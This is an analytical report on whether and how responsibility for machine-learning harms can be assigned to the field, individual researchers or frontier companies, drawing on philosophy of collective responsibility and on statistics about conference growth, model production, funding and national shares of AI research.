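# Why collective responsibility is hard to assign in machine learning, and which precedents apply

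## What it takes for a research field to be responsible together

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly everything companies now sell as artificial intelligence uses it, from software that scores loan applications to chatbots that write code. When one of these systems does harm, or people fear that the next one will, someone usually says that "the field" should answer for it or do something. Philosophers call this collective responsibility, meaning responsibility that falls on a group, not only on its individual members, for an outcome or a task.

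Scientists have occasionally tried to take responsibility as a field. Nuclear physicists agreed to keep results secret early in the Second World War, and molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to set conditions for their own experiments. Whether machine learning researchers could do something similar depends on what kind of group they are and on what "responsible" means, since the word has two senses that people often confuse.

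### Answering for harm, and having a task

Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable for a harm that has already happened. Assigning it requires explaining how the harm was caused and, on most accounts, finding fault. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring something about or prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005, revised 2022) describes ascribing forward-looking responsibility as charging an agent with achieving a better state of affairs while leaving the agent to judge how.

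The party that caused a problem is sometimes not the party that can remedy it. Suppose a graduate student carelessly assembled a dataset ten years ago, and its bias has since spread through a dozen products. The student may deserve some blame but can now do almost nothing to fix it. A cloud-computing company that had no part in the mistake might be able to contain the bias within a week. The political philosopher Robert Goodin made the same point about welfare.

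Forward-looking responsibility also requires much less of a group. Critics of collective blame have long objected that groups have no minds or intentions and so cannot be at fault. In 1948, H. D. Lewis called collective blame barbarous. Defenders reply that a company can respond to reasons and act on them, which may be all that blame requires. That dispute is still open, but much of it is irrelevant to what a group should do next. For that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the group needs only to be able to act and to take charge of the task.

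Engineers and lawyers need finer distinctions between kinds of responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts four senses from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causing something, having a role with duties attached, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Role responsibility is the forward-looking sense, and the paper proposes that a role is sensibly assigned when each duty is clear, suits the context, is within the person's ability, and doesn't conflict with their other duties. An engineer who can meet a delivery date only by shipping something unsafe has a badly designed role, whatever the engineer then decides.

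### The problem of many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about government. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (2014 online edition), he observed that so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. He argued that the two usual solutions, appealing to the hierarchy or to the collective, both distort the notion of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused and chose. So the problem of many hands does not by itself show that the group is responsible.

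Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the problem into computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She found it at four levels. No one person makes all the decisions in the organisations that produce software. Within those organisations, separate teams write separate modules and reuse modules written elsewhere. The finished program depends on other programs. It also depends on hardware, so after an accident it may be unclear whether the code, the machine or the connection between them failed.

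Machine learning adds to the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) traces a model's development through the people involved. Somebody formulates the problem and picks the data, somebody else chooses the type of model, others train many versions and select the best, and others monitor it in use. When the model makes an error, any of them may have introduced it. Many builders also start from a pre-trained model, which another organisation has trained for general purposes. That model is itself the work of many people, so the same problem arises within it.

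Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer in images with an expected accuracy of 94%. Suppose that a university group collected the photographs, mostly of pale skin, for research. A large company trained a general image model and released it for free. A start-up fine-tuned that model, training it further on the university's photographs at a small fraction of the original cost, and sold the result to a hospital. The program then misses a melanoma on a dark-skinned patient. The university never meant its photographs for clinical use. The large company promised nothing about how its model would perform on skin. The start-up reported its accuracy honestly and can point out that six errors in a hundred were expected. The hospital had no way to inspect the model. Each of these excuses is partly valid, which makes it hard to assign responsibility for the missed melanoma.

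This pattern appeared in computing well before machine learning became dominant. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, killed or injured patients in six accidents between 1985 and 1987. The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* examines the machine together with its manufacturer, the hospitals and the government regulator, and warns students against settling on a single point of blame, such as the programmer.

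Harm in such cases still has human causes. Porter and colleagues recommend a test under which something counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, the skin-cancer case has at least four human causes, but no single party combined the knowledge, the control and the fault. Responsibility is divided, with the university answerable for one feature of the outcome and the start-up for another. A true void, in which nobody is responsible for any part of the outcome, is different and probably rarer. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm back through reused models as a technical problem that people can solve.

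### Organised groups and mere collections

When no individual can be held responsible, a group may be, depending on how it is organised. An organised group, such as a company or professional society, has identifiable members and a procedure for deciding and acting as one. The philosopher Peter French, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, looks for three features: ways of choosing a common course of action, enforced standards of conduct stricter than those of wider society, and defined roles through which individuals exercise powers. Such a group continues to exist when its members change. People waiting at a bus stop have none of these features, and most writers on the subject hold that a mere collection of people cannot bear responsibility as a group.

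Virginia Held disagreed in a 1970 paper, using cases of strangers who look on while somebody suffers violence. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, gives a sharper version. A few subway passengers see a bully beating a defenceless person. The bully is stronger than any one of them, and nobody intervenes, although two of them together could stop him.

No passenger had a duty to take on the bully alone, but Held argues that this does not excuse them as a group. They knew what was happening and what it called for, and together they could have stopped it. They had no way of deciding to act together, but they could have made one on the spot. The collection of passengers is therefore to blame for "failing to transform itself into an organized group capable of taking action", even though a lack of organisation is usually an excuse.

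Held also said that this blame reaches every member, though in different proportions. Schmid objects that it is unclear what each passenger is to blame for. No passenger could have subdued the bully alone, and going alone to the victim's aid was more than morality required. Each did have a duty to try to organise the others, but that is an individual duty, so an account based on it no longer involves the group. Schmid also imagines a passenger who calls the police, appeals to everyone in the car and gets no answer. She belongs to the collection that failed, yet she did nothing wrong. Schmid's own view is that the failure belongs to all the passengers if they were jointly aware of it as theirs, while the blame falls on those who refused.

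The objection counts against how Held distributes blame. It counts less against the forward-looking half of her argument, because on either view each passenger had a duty to try to organise the others. But her case is easy because the need is obvious and talking to the other passengers takes almost no effort. A group's ability to prevent a harm is also not enough to give it a duty to do so. It must be fair to expect that group to take on the task, given the other demands on it.

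### Machine learning as a field

Machine-learning researchers work in universities and companies, and many move between the two or hold posts in both. They publish mainly at annual conferences, where other researchers review the submissions and decide which to accept. The work is often public by then, because researchers post preprints, which are papers put online before peer review or without it. A conference that rejects a paper therefore cannot keep people from reading it. Researchers need no licence or oath to enter the field, and no governing body can expel them from it. Today's most capable general models come from frontier laboratories, nearly all of which are companies.

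Researchers also share working components. Large technology companies maintain free toolkits that others build on, and Cooper and colleagues note that these often include pre-trained models such as Google's language model BERT. Some developers release open weights, the trained parameters of a model, so that anyone can run and alter it without going through them. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, Cooper (2024) divides the supply chain of generative AI, which produces text and images, into stages. These run from creating the original works and data, through curating datasets, pre-training and fine-tuning the model, to releasing, using and aligning it (adjusting how it behaves). A different organisation may handle each stage. A research result can also be a product, since a company can put the parameters released with a paper straight into a commercial service.

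Machine learning, judged by French's features, is a mere collection of people with organised groups inside it. A frontier laboratory can decide, discipline its staff and answer for what it did, but the field as a whole cannot, so only an argument like Held's is available for the field. Her argument fits imperfectly because everyone in the subway car sees the same assault, whereas machine-learning researchers disagree about which dangers are real and are too numerous to settle the question informally. But they are hardly strangers, since they read and review one another's work and meet every year. They also joined by choice and can leave, and even Jan Narveson, a sceptic about collective responsibility, thinks that this kind of membership excuses the least.

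### Six questions about any field

One can check a particular field against these ideas by asking six questions. Medicine is a useful first case because it does well on most of them.

A group must be able to identify its members to hold them to its rules. Doctors, for example, have a register that anyone can check. It also matters who funds the work, because funders can attach conditions to it and override the moral objections of the people doing it. Patients, insurers and governments pay for medicine, and an insurer or a health service can decline to cover a treatment.

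Is there a control point, a step that work must pass through and where somebody can refuse it? A grant, a journal, a licence or a scarce material can serve as one. In medicine the main control point is the licence, and control over prescription drugs is a lesser one. This question and the one about membership are closest to French's features. The other questions concern the conditions under which a group has to act, and a group with excellent internal rules can still fail on them.

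A field's ability to be responsible together depends partly on whether members can see when others break its rules. If they cannot, each member has reason to suspect the rest and little reason to follow the rules. Medicine meets this condition only fairly well. Doctors leave records, work beside colleagues and have patients who complain, but the English general practitioner Harold Shipman still murdered patients for more than twenty years before his arrest in 1998.

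People keep a promise more easily when they don't lose their job or their lead over a rival by keeping it. A doctor who declines to perform a forbidden procedure loses a fee, but competitors are under the same rule. If outsiders can carry on the work, restraint may change who does it without changing whether it happens. Most countries limit this in medicine by making it an offence to practise without a licence, though clinics abroad do sell treatments that a patient's own doctor is not allowed to offer.

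A strong answer to one question can make up for a weak answer to another, so counting good answers is a poor way to judge a field. For example, a field with no membership list could still hold back if all its work needed a material that a single supplier controlled.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Counts of people, papers, models and countries help show who belongs to a field and who pays. They give the field's size and show whether a few organisations dominate it. They can't establish that anyone has a duty, and they don't measure influence, since a first-year student and the head of a laboratory each count as one author.

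Tracing studies look for a paper's influence on a product, or a released model's role in a harm. At best they establish a causal link, which is necessary for blame but far from sufficient. They also capture contributions that leave records, such as citations and downloads, better than they capture advice and shared know-how.

Researchers can test directly whether a code of ethics or a conference rule changes what people do. Such a test usually covers a short period and only the people who took part, so it leaves out those who never submit to the conference or never read the code.

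In testimony and argument, researchers give their reasons for continuing or stopping, including the claim that someone else would do the work anyway. A sincere account is good evidence of the speaker's motives but weak evidence of what would have happened had the speaker stopped, and one has to assess the reasoning separately from the person who offers it.

Historical cases can show that restraint was possible under certain conditions, and how long it lasted. But there are few of them, people remember them because they were dramatic, and they differ from machine learning in many ways at once, so it helps to ask the same six questions about each. Recent cases from the AI industry avoid most of those differences, but their outcomes are still open, and the main source for what a company did is often its own account.

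## Counts of people and papers: how fast the field has grown

Machine learning has no register of members, so people estimate its size from publications, conference registrations and conference submissions. All three have risen steeply, but at different rates, and each measure omits some researchers and counts others twice.

### Publications, attendance and submissions

The broadest series covers AI publications. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports about 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, growth of just under 9% a year. Its compilers use an automatic classifier to pick out AI papers from the English-language computer science records in OpenAlex, an open bibliographic database. The count gives routine applications of old methods the same weight as new methods, and it leaves out work that companies never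 publish.

Attendance at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the field's largest annual meeting, has grown much faster. A fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 1,354 registrants in 2010 and about 26,380 in 2025, an average increase of 22% a year. The 2025 figure includes more than 2,000 people who attended online. It is approximate, since the sheet's separate totals for the two sites and for online attendance add up to about 27,330. Registration had reached 22,823 in 2020, when the meeting was entirely online, but fell by a third over the next two years.

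Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives 30,709 for 2026, up 42% from 2025. That figure comes from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, not from the conference. The 2026 meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December (NeurIPS, October newsletter, 2026), so there is no attendance figure for it yet.

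Submissions to other conferences have surged too. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received roughly 490 submissions in 2017 and 19,525 in 2026, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026). The International Conference on Machine Learning received 26,600 valid submissions in 2026, according to *Rejoinder* (2026), a paper on peer review. Researchers often send a rejected paper to the next conference, so adding these totals would count many papers more than once.

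The number of papers can grow because more people write them or because each person writes more, perhaps with AI tools. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects separately by dividing the credit for each paper equally among its authors. The number of papers in a year then equals the number of authors multiplied by the average credit per author. Growth in the number of authors accounted for 102.7% of the growth in AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, and for 101.4% of the growth in ICLR submissions between 2017 and 2025. The shares exceed 100% because average credit per author fell slightly. This fits the caution in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) that conference counts do not establish automation as the cause of the growth.

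The mean number of authors on an accepted NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). The problem of many hands has therefore grown within individual papers as well as across the field.

### How many members are newcomers

Suppose a field starts with N members and grows at a rate r each year, and nobody leaves. After T years it has N(1 + r)^T members, of whom N were there at the start. The share who joined in the last T years is therefore:

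1 − (1 + r)^(−T)

NeurIPS attendance grew at about 22% a year. On these assumptions, the share of people at the conference who arrived within the last three years is 1 − 1/1.22³, or about 45%. This result depends heavily on which data series is used for the growth rate.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Newcomers over three years, if nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 2013–2024 | 9% | 22% |
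| NeurIPS submissions | 2020–2025 | 18% | 39% |
| NeurIPS attendance | 2010–2025 | 22% | 45% |
| ICLR submissions | 2017–2026 | 51% | 71% |

Every row except attendance counts papers rather than people. The result from Li and colleagues makes papers a fair proxy, but the percentages differ greatly in scope. The 22% comes from a series that covers all of AI in computer science, and the 71% comes from a single conference that was small in 2017.

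The assumption that nobody leaves is false. NeurIPS attendance fell between 2020 and 2023, and putting those two years into the formula gives a negative share of newcomers. Departures make the true share higher, because some newcomers replace people who left. If a fraction d of members leaves each year, regardless of how long they have been in the field, the share becomes 1 − ((1 − d)/(1 + r))^T. If the field grows by 22% a year and 10% of members leave each year, the three-year share rises from 45% to about 60%. The 10% is illustrative, though Li and colleagues found substantial turnover among computer-science authors.

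Repeat visitors have the opposite effect. Many researchers attend a conference one year, skip two and come back, and the formula counts them as new each time the total rises. It would also count as new anyone who first attends after years of working in or near the field. Yasser Roudi, for example, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London who studies disordered systems, told The Transmitter that he had never been to NeurIPS, partly because visas are so hard to get (*Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, 2026).

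Many newcomers bring norms, meaning shared expectations about conduct that colleagues enforce on one another, and the formula also leaves these out. Li and colleagues found that most people who posted their first computer-science preprint on arXiv had already published elsewhere, and the NeurIPS chairs describe entrants with backgrounds ranging from statistical physics to psychology. Some of their norms may be stricter than the ones they find in machine learning. A psychologist, for instance, has probably needed an ethics board's approval before running an experiment on people.

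### Whether growth weakens norms

Researchers learn their field's norms from supervisors, reviewers and older colleagues. If newcomers arrive faster than experienced members can teach them, they may learn mostly from one another, and shared norms may fade. Size also matters because a small group can argue in one room. About 140 people attended the Asilomar meeting of 1975, whereas NeurIPS draws more than 26,000. But head counts show only that norms could have been diluted, not that they were. Experienced members could still teach newcomers well even if half the field were new, and a field with hardly any newcomers could have poor norms to begin with.

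Peer review is a good place to look for dilution because reviewers apply the field's standards to everyone else's work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) compiles the conferences' own records. ICLR's list of reviewers grew from 8,950 in 2024 to 18,325 in 2025. Even if every 2024 reviewer returned, 51% of the 2025 list would be new. The same subtraction for NeurIPS gives at least 34%. These figures are firmer than the estimates from attendance because departures could only raise them, though reviewers new to one conference may have reviewed for another.

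In that year both conferences added reviewers faster than submissions grew. They did not add area chairs, the more senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, at the same pace. Submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1 at ICLR and from 11.2 to 13.0 at NeurIPS. Reviewer numbers then fell behind too. ICLR's 2026 fact sheet lists 21,674 reviewers, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. That is 18% more than in 2025, while submissions rose by about 68%.

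Conferences ask authors to review in return for having their own papers reviewed, but new authors often don't qualify. Arbuzov and colleagues cite ICLR's count that about a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review. They also estimate that reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took 184,000 hours, assuming two hours per careful review. Experienced people don't always agree to help. NeurIPS (2026) reported that the organisers of the 2026 workshops invited 1,021 reviewers, mostly from lists of the best reviewers of past years, and recruited 353.

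The NeurIPS chairs wrote that recruiting at this scale makes it more likely that inexperienced people handle a paper, and that in 2025 they had more first-time area chairs than before. They also relied less on reviewers' bids for papers, because of collusion rings (groups of researchers who arrange to favour one another's work) and fake reviewer accounts. Even so, they judged that decisions on balance met the standard of earlier years, and said the acceptance rate of 24.5% was in line with the past. The steady rate only weakly supports that judgment, since a committee can accept the same share of papers whether they are better or worse.

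Two NeurIPS experiments, in 2014 and 2021, provide better evidence. In each, two independent committees reviewed the same sample of submissions, and the second rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. If each committee had picked a quarter of the papers at random, the second would have rejected about three quarters of the first's choices, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the experiments, as *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* points out, and reviewers were about as inconsistent after the growth as before it.

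That is evidence against the simple idea that more people means worse judgment. It doesn't rule out later damage, because submissions have more than tripled since 2021 and nobody has published a third experiment at the new scale. Agreement between committees also measures only reliability, and two committees could agree perfectly while both ignored whether a paper was dangerous.

Invented citations look like a more direct sign of failing norms, because checking that a reference exists is about the least an author should do. The Transmitter reported on an analysis that found many papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 cited works that do not exist, which suggests that the authors had a chatbot write the references. *Position* (2026), a paper on automated submissions, cites a report of more than 50 such "hallucinations" in submissions to ICLR 2026. The report comes from GPTZero, which sells software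 for detecting AI-written text and so profits from concern about the problem. Fifty is few compared with 19,525 submissions, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many papers GPTZero checked.

Even a reliable rate of invented citations would not show that growth was to blame. Tools that write plausible references became common in the same years that the field grew fastest, and a professor can misuse them as easily as a first-year student. The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track treated the tools as the danger when they required authors to write their 2026 papers substantially themselves, and NeurIPS (2026) described AI-written papers as an "acute risk" to peer review. Tying invented citations to growth would require comparing newcomers with established authors who had the same tools, and none of these counts makes that comparison.

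In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans used citation records from many disciplines to study the effects of field size. They found that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations go increasingly to the papers that are already the most cited, and new work has more trouble displacing them. They suggest that readers who can't keep up fall back on well-known work. They studied scientific progress, not conduct, so any lesson about norms is an inference. Established norms might last longer in a large field, since newcomers would keep reading the same famous papers, but it would be hard to get a new warning about a danger to everyone who needed to hear it.

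### What growth has added

The field's growth has also brought in people who mainly study the harm machine learning can do. NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers in 2025, by its own count, or about one for every 34 technical reviewers. FAccT, a separate conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, first met in 2018 and drew about 630 people in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. NeurIPS accepted 102 workshops for 2026, including one called "AI for Peace" and another on the safety and security of AI agents, subjects so specialised that they would have had trouble filling rooms at a conference of 1,354 people.

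These groups are small compared with the whole field, and having ethicists at a conference doesn't mean that anyone else follows their advice. Still, they are some evidence that newcomers can add to the field's concern for consequences as well as dilute it. Much of the organised concern arrived as the field grew, so the field of 2010 is a doubtful baseline for measuring any decline.

Organisers are also trying to teach norms deliberately. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) announced forums where area chairs would discuss and define their specialities' standards before the submission deadline, along with penalties for area chairs who neglect their duties. Small fields can usually leave such standards and duties unspoken. However, these norms concern fair and careful reviewing, and a field could become very good at reviewing without agreeing on what research it should avoid.

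A very large field can still defend a norm quickly, as machine learning researchers showed in March 2026. On 23 March the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook that appeared to bar submissions from researchers at a wide range of institutions under United States sanctions. Researchers objected that this was unfair and restricted academic freedom, and some called for a boycott. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review for the conference that year. By 27 March the organisers had apologised and narrowed the policy to what they said the law required, The Transmitter reported. The researchers managed this without a membership list or a vote. But they were defending openness, which benefits most of them, and refusing to review requires little sacrifice. A norm that required them to give up a promising line of work would be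 much harder to defend this way.

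## Counts of models: the whole field or a few companies

According to a Stanford HAI report, companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities made one. Companies and universities built five more together, and other organisations made the remaining two. Yet universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and companies only 11.5%. Responsibility for what AI does might therefore seem to lie with a few companies if we count only models, but with a large academic community if we count only papers.

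### What each count includes

The count of models comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of machine-learning models and manually marks some as notable. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can qualify if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance on a recognised task, or historical importance. (A shorter description on Epoch AI's website puts the citation threshold at 1,000.) A model can also qualify if it cost at least $1 million to train or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Epoch AI's staff can add other models at their discretion.

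These criteria favour companies, especially in the latest year. Stanford HAI used a copy of the database from 12 February 2026, and hardly any model collects thousands of citations within months. A model from 2025 was therefore more likely to qualify through its cost or number of users. Universities certainly built more than one model in 2025, but few were expensive, popular or the best at something. Epoch's staff also find models partly by watching the news and the leading laboratories, and may take months to add less prominent ones. Only 1,128 of the 3,731 models in the database meet any of the criteria, according to Epoch AI.

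The count of papers has the opposite bias, because it counts routine work the same as major work and omits research that companies don't publish. Stanford HAI also excludes papers whose authors' affiliations are unknown. That group may be large, since the underlying database lists no country for 39% of the 2024 papers, often because the author's institution is missing.

Citations may be a fairer measure of influence, but the fall in the number of highly cited company papers overstates how far companies have withdrawn from influential research. Counting only papers without outside co-authors, companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six of those from 2024. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so it wrote at least one of them with outside co-authors.

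OpenAI released the most notable models in 2025, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. Those three made about 44% of the total. Adding Anthropic's seven and xAI's five brings the share to 57%. These are counts of releases, so a company that releases several versions of a model can rank above one that puts all its effort into a single system.

### How companies took the lead

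Brookings, a Washington think tank, says a small number of companies have begun to erase the division of labour that universities and companies had in AI research for decades. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced the change in a 2023 article in *Science*. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from the institute where two of them worked, attributes companies' dominance to their computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers.

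Computing power matters because larger models have generally performed better, and training them takes many expensive chips. Ahmed and colleagues found that in 2021 companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones. Canadian academics' demand for graphics chips on a national computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only a fifth of it. Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, was becoming too expensive for academics.

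The gap has probably widened since. Stanford HAI reports that the world's computing capacity for AI has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, mainly because the largest cloud companies have been building data centres. At that rate, capacity multiplies about 36 times in three years, so a university that bought chips in 2022 and added none would have about 1/36 of its original share by the end of that period.

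Companies also collect data by serving their customers. WhatsApp users, for example, were sending about 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Companies can also pay for all this on a scale that governments have not matched. United States agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The first figure covers only one country, but it would take more than 200 governments allocating that much to match the second. Corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion in 2025, as Lynch reports in *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

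High salaries helped companies hire the people who could use these resources. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, but by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies also hired eight times as many AI professors as they had in 2006. Fortune (2025) reported that companies were offering new PhDs huge pay packages and warned of an academic brain drain.

More recently, however, Stanford HAI found that industry's share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. Companies hired about the same number in both years (280 and 288), while the number hired by universities rose from 79 to 145. This is some evidence against a continuing exodus to industry, but it covers only first jobs, and a researcher who starts at a university can later leave for a company. Across all of computing, industry's share of new PhDs hardly changed, from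 60.4% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2025, according to CRA, the association of North American computing departments.

### The case against the frontier laboratories alone

One view is that only the frontier laboratories are responsible for what the most capable models do. A laboratory decides what to train, how to test it and whether to release it. Customers used 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which connects them to a model on the company's computers. The company can therefore still alter the model or switch it off. The laboratories also know more about their models than outsiders do, partly because they keep so much secret, and they take the profits. Finally, they are organised groups, so a chief executive can order a halt to training.

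These are good reasons for blame, which usually depends on control and knowledge. The weakest is the ability to stop, because a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a rival. It is also unclear which companies the argument covers. Epoch AI classes a model as frontier if, when it was released, it was among the ten models trained with the most computing power. A company could therefore drop out of the class because its competitors had trained bigger models, even though its own product was no safer.

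The argument also covers only harms from the most capable models. Neither the start-up that sold the skin-cancer program nor the university that took the photographs came close to building one.

### The case against the whole field

People who hold the whole field responsible point out that the laboratories drew on universities for their methods and staff. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the intellectual foundations of generative AI to universities. The 288 new PhDs who joined companies in 2024 all trained there, and academics review companies' papers and build many of the tests on which companies compete.

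Researchers also give companies prestige, which helps those companies recruit. Papers involving private companies receive about twice as many citations as others, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* that 12% of industry-funded papers at leading conferences were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Citations don't prove approval of a company, since researchers may cite its papers because it could afford experiments that they could not.

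This argument has no obvious stopping point. Mathematicians, chip designers and taxpayers also contributed to today's models, and few people would hold a writer of algebra textbooks responsible for a chatbot. A defender can reply that machine-learning researchers are different because they know where their work goes and benefit when companies adopt it. But if responsibility depends on knowledge and benefit, academics bear some of it but less than the laboratories, which have more of both.

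The roles of discovering things and applying them also aren't cleanly split between academics and companies. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and companies were using it in their own models almost immediately. An academic who improves the transformer is working on both a scientific problem and a company's product.

### A university benchmark that companies train to beat

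A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, for example, tests whether a program can tell if a film review is favourable. Ahmed and colleagues found that academics held the best result on this kind of test 77% of the time until 2017. From 2020 onwards, companies always held it, alone or with universities.

Suppose a university group publishes a more worrying benchmark. It consists of 500 pieces of software with hidden security flaws and a program that checks whether an AI system has found each one. The group wants to warn the public about what AI can do. Companies want a high score because it helps sell their products, so they train their models on thousands of similar tasks, reinforcing whatever works. The best score rises from 15% to 93% in two years. (This pace is realistic, since Lynch gives the same figures for AI agents' success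 on cybersecurity problems in 2024 and 2026.) A criminal then uses one of these models to break into a hospital's computers.

The view that only the laboratories are responsible, and that the university group only measured, seems largely right about blame. The company chose to train for the skill, saw the scores and sold the model anyway. It could have written its own security tasks if the university had published none. The benchmark also did some good, because without it the public might not have known how quickly the danger was growing.

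But the university group had a choice that is left out of the laboratories-only view. It could have published the scores and kept the tasks and the checking program private. This would have made the benchmark less useful for training, but also harder for other researchers to verify. The group could weigh that drawback before publication, when no company was yet involved.

The whole-field view accounts for this choice and for the reviewers who accepted the benchmark without asking about misuse. But it also extends responsibility to everyone else in the field, including a speech recognition researcher who has never heard of the benchmark. It is hard to see what she should have done differently.

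### Grading responsibility by power and knowledge

A natural compromise is to hold people more responsible the more power they had over the outcome and the more they knew about the danger. Held thought that members of a group bear blame in different proportions, and this is one way to set those proportions. In the hospital case, the company's chief executive would bear a lot of responsibility, the engineers who ran the training less, the benchmark's authors a little, and the speech researcher none.

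I would expect most people to accept that ranking, but it is an easy case because power and knowledge mostly go together in it.

The ranking is harder when one party has the knowledge and another has the power. A cloud provider may be able to cut off a training run while knowing nothing about the model, and an academic who studies AI's hacking skills may understand the danger well but have no power over it. The compromise doesn't settle which of them is more responsible. It also needs a rule about deliberate ignorance, since otherwise a company could reduce its responsibility by not testing its models. Judging companies by what they ought to have known would solve this, but machine learning has no body with the authority to decide what that is.

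Another difficulty is that if ten thousand researchers each bear a tiny part of the responsibility, each can reasonably think their part too small to act on, which recreates the problem of many hands. Grading blame also doesn't determine who should act next. The benchmark's creators deserved little blame for the attack on the hospital, yet only they could have kept the checking program private.

### Who belongs and who pays

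Nobody can list everyone who works in machine learning. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States alone, but that figure comes from a data company's search for people with visible AI work and would change with the definition. Frontier companies are much easier to list, since five of them made more than half of the notable models of 2025. But a rule that binds only universities or only companies would stop applying to a researcher who moved from one to the other.

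Papers and models are funded differently. Gnewuch and Ruas checked the acknowledgements of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Public or non-profit organisations had funded 51% of the papers and large technology companies about 10%, while the rest named no funder. The company figure is a minimum, because employees rarely acknowledge their salary as funding. In 2020 about 11% of papers acknowledged industry funding, but Ahmed and colleagues found that 38% of papers at leading conferences had an author from industry.

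A public funder can attach conditions to a large part of academic research. It could, for example, refuse a grant for the security benchmark unless the researchers kept the tasks private. But companies and their investors pay for nearly all the leading models, and a public funder cannot impose grant conditions on a company that trains a model with its own money.

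## Counts by country: an international field without a common authority

Even a company that needs no research grants has to obey the law where it operates. How much of machine learning any one government could regulate depends on how the field is spread among countries, and estimates of that spread vary with the measure used.

### Where the models and papers come from

These are Stanford HAI's figures:

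| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5, Europe 2 |
| AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | Europe 19.5% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 46 | 41 | Hong Kong 15, Australia 14 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | Europe 3.0% |
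| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | Germany 529, United Kingdom 523 |

The United States leads on models, the most-cited papers and data centres, and China leads on the rest. Some of these leads are weaker than they look. The count of data centres ignores their size. China's share of patents is very large, but American patents receive more than half of the citations in later AI patents. The American lead in highly cited papers was 64 to 33 in 2021 and has shrunk quickly since.

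Country counts also depend on how papers are credited. Stanford HAI credits a paper to every country where one of its authors works, so a joint paper from Stanford and Tsinghua counts for both the United States and China, and the country totals for the 100 most-cited papers add up to more than 100. Stanford HAI also counts Hong Kong separately from China, and combining them would probably put China ahead of the United States on that measure.

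The publication shares are the weakest figures because 39.3% of the 2024 papers have no known country. If those papers are distributed among countries like the rest, the ranking doesn't change. China's share becomes 29%, Europe's 18%, and India's and the United States' about 12% each. For the United States to overtake China, its share of the unknown papers would have to exceed China's by about 27 percentage points, which is possible but would be a very large imbalance. India's lead over the United States would vanish if the American share of the unknown papers were just 1 percentage point larger than the Indian share, so the data can't establish which of the two ranks higher.

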